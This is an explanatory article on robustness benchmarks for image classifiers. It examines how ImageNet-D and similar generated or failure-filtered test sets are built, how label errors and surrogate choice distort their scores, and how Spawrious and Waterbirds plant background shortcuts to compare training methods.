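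Crowd workers then looked at a sample of the images and answered whether they could recognize the object in each one and whether it could be used as that object. Each task had up to 20 images, with traps mixed in. The traps were an image that clearly shows the object, one that clearly doesn't, and repeated images to check whether the worker gave the same answer twice. Zhang and colleagues threw out the answers of anyone who failed a trap. In total, 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks, with 91.09% agreement.

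These checks are good at catching careless workers, but they don't make the rule any stricter. A worker could accept an image if either answer was yes, so an object nobody would recognize as a chair still counts as one if a person could sit on it. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because ImageNet-D contains combinations that rarely exist, where appearance may be a poor guide. But a classifier learns categories from how things look. If it is shown a wooden crate labelled "chair" and answers "crate", ImageNet-D counts this as a failure to cope with an unusual material.

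Zhang and colleagues report a single agreement figure for the two questions, so we can't tell how many images passed only because of the object's possible use. They also don't define "agreement". If it means the share of answers that accepted the label, then workers rejected it about 9% of the time, though some of those rejections may be mistakes.

Label error can't be very large in the full image pool, before any selection. A CLIP model classified 95.8% of the generated background pictures correctly, so at most about 4% are out-of-class, unless CLIP often gives the right label to pictures without the object. Out-of-class images at that rate would lower the measured accuracy of a 90%-accurate classifier by less than 4 points. They are a much bigger problem in a set that keeps only the pictures models get wrong, because nearly all of them end up in that set.

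### Rebuilding a photograph without changing it

An image can show the right object and still be hard for a model to recognize for reasons unrelated to the attribute being tested, such as damage from the editing process. The usual control is to run photographs through the same process without asking for a change. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the process.

Prabhu and colleagues found a loss of at most 0.4 points, or two images, for LANCE. Li and colleagues found a loss of 1 or 2 points for most models on ImageNet-E. That matters little for the largest drops, but it is a large part of the 2.7 points that the ResNet-50 lost on enlarged objects.

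The control rules out the explanation that passing through the generator alone makes photographs unrecognizable. It doesn't test for label errors, because a photograph of a typewriter still shows a typewriter when no edit is requested. It also can't detect the unrequested changes that come with an edit.

The control, which rebuilds photographs without editing them, probably also understates the damage done by real edits. Null-text inversion fits LANCE's generation process to the original caption, so rebuilding the photograph is the easiest case. The Fréchet Inception distance from the originals was 13.6 for the rebuilt photographs and 55.4 for the edited ones. Some of the edited photographs' distance comes from the intended change, but editing also makes the generator draw new surfaces and edges, which the control doesn't test.

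LANCE's baseline of random word changes is a harder control, because its images are almost as far from the originals (51.6). Subtracting the baseline's drop from LANCE's leaves 4.8 points for ResNet-50, 2.9 for ViT-B, 4.6 for ConvNeXt and 1.9 for CLIP, which had the largest drop before the subtraction and has the smallest after it. The subtraction isn't quite fair to LANCE, since a random word can also change the background or a companion object, and some of the failures this causes are real. A random edit may also change the object itself, because Prabhu and colleagues describe no rule that keeps the class name unchanged.

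Label errors are less of a concern for ImageNet-E than for LANCE because ImageNet-E keeps the object's original pixels, but editing the background could still damage the area around the object's edge. A control that regenerates the background at full strength while keeping the same kind of scene would measure that damage more directly, much as the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9 measured the effect of pasting.

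## What happens when only images that fool other models are kept?

The filters described so far remove pictures that don't show the right object. ImageNet-D also removes pictures that models classify correctly. Zhang and colleagues needed this second filter because their image pool turned out to be easy. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large CLIP-style model, correctly classified 95.8% of the background pictures, 94.0% of the texture pictures and 93.8% of the material pictures. It scores 74.6% on ImageNet photographs and 66.9% on ObjectNet, so it was more accurate on generated pictures, such as benches in swimming pools and knitted backpacks, than it is on ordinary photographs.

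### How ImageNet-D chooses its images

The selection has four steps:

1. Generate the pool and label each picture with the category in its prompt.
2. Have several surrogate models classify every picture.
3. Keep a picture only if all the surrogates get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues call such a picture a shared failure.
4. Have people remove pictures that are out-of-class, poorly drawn or show more than one category.

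The final set uses four surrogates. Three are CLIP-style models: ViT-L/14, a version of it that takes larger images, and one built on a ResNet-50. The fourth is an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier.

An ideal hard test set would contain pictures that every model gets wrong, including future models. Nobody can check that, so Zhang and colleagues test whether the failures are transferable, meaning that target models not used in the selection also score low on them. They tried one to eight surrogates, drawing on four more candidates (two further CLIP models, a vision transformer and VGG16). Each time, they collected the background pictures that all the surrogates got wrong and tested three target models on them. The targets' accuracy fell as the number of surrogates grew, but more slowly after four, which is presumably why they settled on four.

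After the human check, 4,835 pictures remained, of which 3,764 vary the background, 573 the material and 498 the texture. The paper doesn't give the size of the pool they were selected from. One of its later experiments uses 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogate models classified correctly, so if those came from the same pool, at most about 4% of the pool was kept for ImageNet-D.

### Scores on the kept images

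Zhang and colleagues tested 20 classifiers that were not surrogates for the final set. The classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-D ranged from 7.4% to 22.0%. The table shows the accuracy of ten of them, in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
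| DenseNet-161 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 69.2 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 29.3 | 21.9 |

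(The ImageNet figures are lower than usual for these models, probably because they cover only the 113 categories in ImageNet-D.)

Accuracy drops by 40 to 60 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-D, far more than on ImageNet-E or LANCE. The changed backgrounds, textures and materials do not explain drops this large. Before any selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 95.8% of the background pictures correctly. Even if it would have scored 100% on plain pictures from the same generator, the changed backgrounds lowered its accuracy by at most 4.2 points. The limit for textures and materials is about 6 points. The model scores 0% on the kept pictures because a picture is kept only if the model misclassifies it.

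Filtering also changes which attributes are hardest. In the unfiltered pool, background pictures were the easiest for CLIP ViT-L/14, but among the kept pictures they are the hardest for nearly every model in the table. About 7 pictures were kept per 100 prompts for backgrounds, 9 for textures and 16 for materials. If each prompt produced the same number of pictures, which the paper doesn't state, changing the material fooled all four surrogates about twice as often as changing the background. Someone who read only the accuracies on ImageNet-D would conclude that backgrounds are the bigger problem.

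Whether the failures transfer depends on how transfer is defined. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2021 work on the same kind of selection, defines filtered images as transferring if an unseen model does not do significantly better on them than the model used for filtering. The surrogates score zero on ImageNet-D, so the failures don't transfer by that standard to CLIP models, which score 22%. Zhang and colleagues require only low accuracy, and all 20 classifiers meet that requirement.

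### The same selection on ordinary photographs

Selecting images that fool models began with real photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of 200 ImageNet classes downloaded from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. The researchers ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph and deleted it if either model got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Then they picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the models left 8,925, limiting how often the same confusion could appear left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on the finished set of 7,500 photographs, while ordinary classifiers score about 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated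 that humans would also score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

Nobody edited these photographs or asked for an unusual background. Choosing them for failure was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar control by applying their selection to ImageNet, keeping only the photographs that all four surrogates misclassify. They call this set ImageNet (Failure). CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 68.0% on all of ImageNet, 11.1% on these photographs and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. The selection therefore lowers accuracy by 57 points on photographs where no attribute was changed on purpose, compared with a 46-point drop on the generated pictures.

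Zhang and colleagues find this encouraging because generated images can expose the failures of unseen models about as well as real ones and are cheaper to collect. That is a fair reading of whether failures transfer. But the control also shows that a drop this large can occur without any change in background, texture or material, so the 46 points can't measure the effect of those attributes.

The two drops can't simply be subtracted from each other, because the surrogates fail on far more ImageNet photographs than generated pictures, and the photographs have label problems of their own. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the ImageNet-D rule to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which people have since relabeled. The rule kept 10.8% of them, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues describe no human check of ImageNet (Failure). If its labels are about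 as bad, and CLIP ViT-B/16 gets no credit on the mislabeled photographs, its accuracy on the correctly labeled ones is

$$\frac{11.09\%}{1-0.414} \approx 18.9\%$$

which is close to the 21.9% on ImageNet-D. This is only a rough estimate, since a model sometimes agrees with a wrong label, but it suggests that the generated set and the photographs are about equally hard once the labels are right.

### Correlated errors

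The accuracy of a target model on the kept pictures depends on how often it fails on the same pictures as the surrogates. It equals

$$1-\frac{P(\text{surrogates and target all wrong})}{P(\text{surrogates all wrong})}$$

Suppose a pool has 10,000 pictures and there is a single surrogate, which gets 500 of them wrong. Those 500 become the test set. Here are four invented targets:

| Target | Errors in the pool | Errors among the 500 kept | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the kept pictures |
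|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 95% | 20% |
| B | 500 | 100 | 95% | 80% |
| C | 1,000 | 200 | 90% | 60% |
| D | 500 | 25 | 95% | 95% |

Target D's errors are unrelated to the surrogate's, so it scores the same on the kept pictures as on the whole pool. Targets A and B are equally accurate on the pool, but A makes the same mistakes as the surrogate, so it scores far lower than B on the kept pictures. Target C makes twice as many mistakes as A on the pool but scores 40 points higher on the kept pictures.

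CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy of 22% on ImageNet-D shows that it misclassifies many of the same pictures as the surrogate models. If its errors were independent of theirs, it would score about as well on ImageNet-D as on the whole pool. Some of these pictures may be hard for any model, perhaps because of the attribute. Others may not show the labeled class, so even a good model would be marked wrong. The models may also have learned similar biases in training, which is quite likely here because the CLIP models were trained on the same collection of captioned images. The accuracy on the kept pictures reflects all of these causes together.

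Some failures also depend on one particular set of weights. In a separate experiment, a baseline ResNet-50 scored 10.2% on ImageNet-D, although a ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates and should score zero. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on this. The baseline was probably a separately trained copy, or they prepared the images differently. If it was a separate copy, about one image in ten was in the set partly because of a narrow error that another training run would have avoided.

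### Out-of-class pictures pile up in the kept set

Keeping only the images that surrogate models misclassify removes most of the good images. It also keeps nearly all of the images that don't show the intended object, because no surrogate can detect an object that isn't there.

Take a pool of 10,000 pictures in which 1% are out-of-class. Of the other 9,900, suppose 4% are shared failures.

- The 100 out-of-class pictures all fool the surrogates and stay in.
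- Of the 9,900 valid pictures, 396 stay in.
- The kept set has 496 pictures, and 100 of them, or about 20%, are out-of-class.

A problem that affected one picture in a hundred now affects one in five. If $e$ is the share of out-of-class pictures in the pool and $q$ is the share of valid pictures that fool all the surrogates, the share in the kept set is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)\,q}$$

Adding surrogate models lowers $q$ but does not change $e$. If this cuts shared failures from 4% to 2%, the share of out-of-class pictures among those kept rises from 20% to 34%.

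Guo measured this effect on the ImageNet validation photographs, using a careful relabeling to decide which of the original labels were wrong.

| Photographs kept | Share of the validation set | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 23.5% | 28% |
| Those all four ImageNet-D surrogates get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Those all of 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

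Only 11% of the photographs that all 66 classifiers get wrong are correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier names anything actually present. These are the pictures that someone building a hard test set wants. Most of the rest are mislabeled or show several objects, in which case the model may have named a different one.

This casts some doubt on the test with one to eight surrogates. People check the pictures in the last step of the pipeline, so the sets used in that test were probably unchecked. Some of the drop in accuracy as surrogates were added may therefore come from a growing share of out-of-class pictures.

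The final ImageNet-D went through the human check, so Guo's 41.4% doesn't apply to it. How much the check helps depends on how strict it is. In the example, reviewers who catch 90 of the 100 out-of-class pictures and wrongly reject 20 good ones leave 10 bad pictures among 386, or 2.6%. Reviewers who catch half and reject no good ones leave 50 among 446, or 11%.

Two older sets show the same range. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassifies in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong, but Guo found no correct answer for 32% of the images that came from ImageNet. For ImageNet-A, one annotator who saw no model outputs judged 10% of the labels wrong (margin of error 5% to 16%), about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. The annotator marked many of the pictures as unclear, so the figure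 is uncertain, but it makes sense that choosing 80 clear dragonfly pictures out of 1,452 works better than removing doubtful ones.

Classifiers score so low on ImageNet-D that the remaining label errors would barely change the results. If 10% of the pictures did not show the labeled class, CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy on the rest would be 24% instead of 22%.

### Small objects and busy scenes

Selection can also favour valid pictures that are hard because of something other than the attribute being tested. Suppose the generator draws ten pictures of a bench in a swimming pool. In nine, the bench stands clearly at the water's edge, and in the tenth only a strip of it shows above the surface. The surrogates recognize the first nine, so the tenth goes into the test set under "background". The selection has introduced a confounding shift, because the tested model fails when the bench is barely visible,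 but the drop in accuracy is attributed to the swimming pool.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and their backgrounds cluttered or unusual. They checked which regions a classifier relied on in 100 of the pictures. In about 70% of the pictures it got wrong, those regions didn't overlap with the object at all. They then turned an object detector, which finds objects before naming them, into a classifier. Accuracy rose from 7.4% to 22.3% with the same underlying network and image size. Much of ImageNet-A's difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the object.

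Guo measured this more directly by applying ImageNet-A's rule to validation photographs of the same 200 classes. In the correctly labeled photographs that the rule kept, the labeled object filled a median of 21% of the image, compared with 44% in all photographs of those classes. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for ImageNet-D, though it would be easy to make by measuring the objects in the pool and in the kept set.

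The 113 categories also contribute unequal numbers of kept pictures, so the average accuracy gives more weight to those where the surrogates shared the most failures. ImageNet-A allows at most 15 pictures per confusion to prevent a single common mistake from filling the set, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such limit.

Keeping only images that fool other models removes those that models get right through shortcuts, as defenders of the practice argue, but it also removes those that models get right by properly recognizing the object, such as a bench. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which studied an automatic method for this kind of filtering, concedes that such a method may remove genuinely easy examples. Low accuracy on the remaining images therefore doesn't show that the models were using shortcuts on the removed ones.

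### Training methods that didn't help

Several training methods make models more robust to the blur, noise and fog of ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them on ImageNet-D with a ResNet-50. One trains on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet. AugMix blends several altered versions of each picture, ANT adds noise designed to be difficult, and DeepAugment distorts pictures with other neural networks. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error, where lower is better.

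| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.8% | 81.7 | 10.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 63.4% | 78.5 | 8.8% |
| AugMix | 66.9% | 74.7 | 8.8% |
| ANT | 66.0% | 76.7 | 10.1% |
| DeepAugment | 66.5% | 70.3 | 9.4% |

All four methods improve results on ImageNet-C, but none does on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't reflect real robustness in their setting and that ImageNet-D is therefore necessary.

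The way the pictures were selected could also explain these results. ImageNet-D contains only pictures that three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. If AugMix taught the ResNet-50 to recognize a thousand pictures in the pool that it used to miss, but CLIP had always recognized them, none of them would be in ImageNet-D and the improvement wouldn't show. The differences in the table are also small. The largest is 1.5 points, or about 70 of the 4,835 pictures. Running the five models on the whole pool would show whether the training methods help with unusual backgrounds and materials.

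Replacing a plain vision transformer with Swin or ConvNeXt, two newer designs, improved accuracy on the background pictures but slightly lowered it on textures and materials. Training a ConvNeXt first on ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection of labeled photographs, improved accuracy on all three attributes, especially backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18 and trained it for ten more rounds, either on ImageNet alone or with 111,098 extra pictures. It scored 8.6% on ImageNet-D without extra pictures and 10.4% with extra ImageNet photographs. When the extra pictures were easy ones from the generated pool, which the surrogates had classified correctly, its accuracy more than tripled to 27.9%.

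The extra pictures had both the unusual attributes and the generator's general look, so we can't tell which of the two the model learned from. On ObjectNet's real photographs, training on the generated pictures gave a score only 1.3 points higher than training on extra ImageNet photographs (26.1% against 24.8%), compared with 17.5 points higher on ImageNet-D. This suggests that much of the gain on ImageNet-D came from the generator's look.

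### How the surrogates affect rankings

In the example with four targets, the model that shared the surrogate's mistakes came last even though it was one of the best on the pool. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured how often this happens with text. Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models, removing the examples that simple classifiers built on that model got right, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples.

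Model rankings changed depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when ranked on a set it had filtered, and none rose. Stronger filter models also pushed scores closer to chance. On one three-way task where most models score 80 to 90%, filtering with the strongest model left no model above 45%, and when scores are that close together, a few examples can change the ranking. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which may spread the penalty more fairly but wouldn't fix the disputed labels.

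Image classifiers are also penalized on test sets they helped select. When Guo ranked 103 classifiers on a sample of ImageNet-Hard, CLIP ViT-L/14, which had selected the images, came last. Correcting the labels moved it up only to 99th. ResNet-50, which had selected the images in ImageNet-A, came last on that set. Label errors seem to matter less for rankings than for accuracy. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that Guo could correct from human labels, no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

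ImageNet-D used three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 as surrogates, so the selection could favor either CLIP models or ImageNet-trained classifiers. The CLIP surrogates should bias the set against other CLIP models, yet those models score about 22%, roughly twice as much as the ImageNet-trained classifiers. This makes it more believable that CLIP models do better on these pictures. But the ResNet-50 surrogate biases the set against the ImageNet-trained classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues don't report any target model's accuracy on the whole pool of images. Rebuilding the set without the CLIP surrogates, and then without the ResNet-50, would show how much of the gap depends on the choice of surrogates.

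It is practical to check how much a filter's results depend on the model used. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026), a set of edited images for testing cultural bias, used one vision-language model to remove images whose context was unclear. A panel of five models then repeated the filtering on a sample of 5,600 images and would have kept 94.2% of the final images. That filter selects clear images, on which good models tend to agree. Agreement would probably be lower for a filter that selects images models get wrong, since failures depend more on the individual model.

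A low score on a new test set built from models' failures may reflect one generation of models more than a lasting weakness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and found that the trend bends sharply at the ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. On ordinary test sets of new photographs, the initial drop in accuracy is smaller, but later models close the gap slowly. The paper also cites Swag, a filtered language test on which the best model scored 59% at publication and BERT scored 86% two months later. By 2026, the best of Guo's classifiers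 scored 91.5% on a sample of ImageNet-A.

### Hard pictures as a search tool

Keeping only images that fool other models is much better suited to finding failures than to measuring them. The ImageNet-D pool seems to have held well over 100,000 images, which would be tedious to search for mistakes by hand. The surrogate models cut this to a few thousand, which people can inspect for patterns. For example, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified a bench in a swimming pool as "swimming trunks", presumably because of the water.

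Hendrycks and colleagues learned from the photographs they considered for ImageNet-A that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. The classifiers' labels for a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". Such mistakes are rare enough to miss in an ordinary test set.

Choosing harder images can also have a statistical advantage. If two models both get 95% of a pool right, most of the pictures don't help distinguish them, and a harder set can separate them with fewer examples. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) tested this with texts and found that a set chosen for difficulty reproduced the ranking on the full collection better than a random sample did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Phang and colleagues, whose rankings were least stable when the filter was so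 strong that most models were near chance.

The practice of keeping only items that models fail on has spread well beyond image classifiers. Guo lists several benchmarks built this way, including ZeroBench, a 2025 set of visual questions that the leading models of the time all failed. He recommends that builders run their selection on a set whose labels people have already checked, to see what share of the items kept is mislabeled. He also checked the kept items themselves. Of 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, 444 showed only the labeled object according to both of two independent relabelings. Classifiers that had no part in the selection averaged 22% on the full 5,735 and twice that, 44%, on the 444. They average 79% on the whole validation set, so the checked photographs are still hard.

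Measuring how often a failure occurs requires new pictures that weren't selected for fooling a model. Someone who spots the bench in the swimming pool can generate, say, 200 new pictures from the same prompt and 200 of a bench in a park, check that all of them show a bench, and test the model on the full set, keeping the easy ones. If the model gets 180 of the park pictures right and 150 of the pool pictures, the accuracy drop is 15 points. Selection doesn't inflate this drop, because pictures were included whether or not a model got them right.

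## How are misleading links between class and background built into generated datasets?

Researchers use the test sets described so far to look for shortcuts in trained models. They can also use generated images to create a shortcut on purpose. They build a misleading link between class and background into the training images and break the link in the test images. They then compare training methods by using each one to train a model on the same data. The comparison works because they know what the shortcut is and how strong it is.

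An experiment on misleading links between class and background needs thousands of pictures of each class on each background, including pairings that are rare in photographs. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated these pictures for *Spawrious*.

### Four dogs and six backgrounds

Spawrious shows four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Lynch and colleagues chose dog breeds as the classes because they look alike, which keeps the task from being trivial. They used four classes so that a model is less likely to be right by chance.

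A program fills a template with a fur colour, breed, pose, place, and time of day or weather, and adds fixed phrases such as "hyperrealistic" and "close up". Each pairing of breed and background has 72 possible prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the images, and a captioning model writes a short description of each one. The program keeps an image only if its caption contains keywords such as "dog". This removes images without a dog, but the word "dog" in a caption doesn't confirm the breed. The dataset has 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each pairing in each of its two parts.

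The first part has one-to-one links, where each breed has its own background. This is the hard version:

| Breed | First training group | Second training group | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | 100% mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | 100% snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | 100% desert |
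| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | 100% jungle |

In the test set, each breed appears on a background that was paired with another breed in training. A model that relied only on the background would get every test image wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right. The two training groups, called environments, differ in how strongly background is linked to breed, and a training method could use that difference to detect that the background is unreliable.

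The second part has many-to-many links, where two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle during training, while labradors and corgis appear on the beach and in snow. The two pairs swap backgrounds in the test. (The paper's list of splits labels this arrangement "easy", but its example of a mistake on the hard version, a bulldog in snow classified as a labrador, fits only this arrangement.) No training image breaks the link, so the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the model needs the dog's appearance only to choose between them.

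All the methods reached 98 to 99% accuracy on new images with the same links between class and background as in training. In the many-to-many part, a model can't score that high without telling the two breeds in each pair apart, so pictures of the wrong breed are probably uncommon.

The easy, medium and hard versions differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues tried random arrangements and assigned the difficulty levels by how well models trained in the ordinary way performed on them, with no theory of why one arrangement is harder than another.

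### Worst-group accuracy

The usual measure for this kind of experiment is worst-group accuracy, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines as the lowest accuracy across predefined subgroups. A group is normally one class with one value of the attribute, such as bulldogs on mountains:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(y,a)} \frac{\text{correct answers in group } (y,a)}{\text{images in group } (y,a)}$$

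where $y$ is the class and $a$ the attribute. The test images in the table form four groups. If a model correctly names 85% of the bulldogs on mountains, 60% of the dachshunds in snow, 80% of the labradors in the desert and 75% of the corgis in the jungle, its average accuracy is 75% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. The average can hide a group on which the model nearly always fails, especially if that group is small.

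### How the training methods did

Lynch and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimizes average error, with five methods meant to discourage shortcuts. Group DRO focuses on whichever group currently has the highest error. IRM trains the network to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE each push the network to represent images from different environments in statistically similar ways. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over all test images, for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy would be the same or lower.

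| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six versions | Same average, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 67.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| CORAL | 79.7 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| CausIRL | 80.4 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | 72.7 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

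All columns but the last are for a ResNet-50. No method reached 70% accuracy on the medium or hard many-to-many versions, which were about equally difficult. Most mistakes fit the planted link between class and background. In the hard one-to-one version, for example, the model trained in the ordinary way most often mistook dachshunds in snow for labradors, which had appeared in snow in the training images.

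The ranking of methods depends on the network. MMD-AAE was the best of the six with a ResNet-18 but did no better than ordinary training with a ResNet-50. Lynch and colleagues don't report how a model does when it trains on every breed in front of every background, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from pictures that are hard for other reasons, such as a white labrador in snow.

Later work has passed 70% worst-group accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, used a CLIP model to find the regions of an image that match "a dog" and trained a classifier, SupER, to rely on those regions. SupER reached 79.9% on the hard many-to-many version. An older method, CnC, reached 78.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

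These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked on validation images with the same backgrounds as the test images, whereas Lynch and colleagues validated only on images with the training backgrounds. Ordinary training averaged 70.7% on this version in the later experiments, compared with 58.7% in the original paper, so this difference in setup alone may account for about 12 points.

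### Compared with Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the standard dataset with a deliberate link between class and background, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses it. The dataset's makers combined bird photographs with landscape photographs so that about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

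Liu and colleagues report that ordinary training reaches an average accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%. In several papers, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy to around 90%. Lynch and colleagues argue that this leaves little room for progress, and they cite earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty. Class balancing has no effect on Spawrious because the dataset already has equal numbers of each breed.

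Generating the whole picture avoids the artifacts of pasting but gives less control. In Waterbirds, the bird's pixels come from a photograph taken independently of the new background. Stable Diffusion draws the dog and the background together, so a snowy background may come with confounding changes in the dog's coat, pose or lighting. A model could then learn to rely on those changes as well as on the snow.

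Liu and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on Waterbirds images with the background removed, which should show how well a model can do without relying on the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, and several methods beat that on the full images. Liu and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned their methods to the benchmark, though removing the background may also make the birds harder to recognize.

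Much of the performance on Waterbirds also seems to come from earlier training on ImageNet. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained ResNets from scratch, and worst-group accuracy was only 32.2% with ordinary training and 28.9% to 32.9% with three methods designed to counter shortcuts. They chose their models by accuracy on images with the usual link between class and background, which also lowers these numbers. A diffusion model trained to generate images of each class reached 79.4%. It classifies an image by finding which class helps it best estimate the noise added to that image.

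### Drawing the shortcut without the object

Swapping backgrounds shows whether a misleading cue can override the object. Another test is to show the model only the cue and see whether it still names the object. Spurious ImageNet does this with 75 real images for each of 100 classes. Each image contains something associated with the class, such as flowers for "hummingbird", but not the object itself.

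MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, found that many of these images fool some classifiers but not others, and that collecting more is slow. They therefore trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make new ones for six classes. For each class, they picked six images that fooled all four of their classifiers and adjusted the generator for 800 steps, using a version of DreamBooth. The training objective adds up three parts:

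$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LDM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} + \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFSL}}$$

The first part is the usual error in estimating noise, computed on the six images. The second is the same error on ordinary pictures of the class, which keeps the generator from losing what it had already learned. The third uses a separate classifier to measure how similar the six images are to the ordinary pictures, and is meant to help the generator separate the cue from the object. $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set the weights of the second and third parts.

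"Spurious accuracy" is the share of these images that a classifier assigns to the class even though the object is missing, so lower is better. It averaged 69% on the Spurious ImageNet images of the six classes and 88% on the generated ones. All four classifiers assigned every image generated for "gondola" to that class.

The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because the four classifiers that judged the results also helped choose the reference images, and MaungMaung and colleagues report no test on a fifth. They also don't report how many generated images really lack the object. If the generator sometimes drew a hummingbird among the flowers, "hummingbird" would be the right answer. It is unclear whether the third part of the objective is useful. The average was 91% without it, and adding it helped at only one of the three weights they tried.

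The cue was also quite specific. A classifier labelled a red flower a hummingbird, but gave a different label when the flower's colour changed. When the prompt put the flower in a clearly visible new setting, the classifiers no longer all labelled it a hummingbird.

### Do rankings on Spawrious carry over?

Researchers plant shortcuts to help them choose a training method, so the ranking of methods on one dataset should hold on others. Liu and colleagues tested many methods on several datasets, using the same type of network. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Waterbirds-100% is a version of Waterbirds whose training images have no exceptions to the link between class and background. SpuCo Dogs contains photographs of small dogs, mostly indoors, and big dogs, mostly outdoors, with 1,000 exceptions among 21,000 training images.

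| Method | Spawrious, average of six versions | Waterbirds-100% | Waterbirds | SpuCo Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupER | 82.9 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 69.7 |
| CnC | 78.1 | 62.1 | 86.5 | 65.6 |
| Group DRO | 68.3 | 56.5 | 87.2 | 83.8 |
| Extra weight on rare groups | 67.9 | 56.4 | 89.3 | 84.7 |
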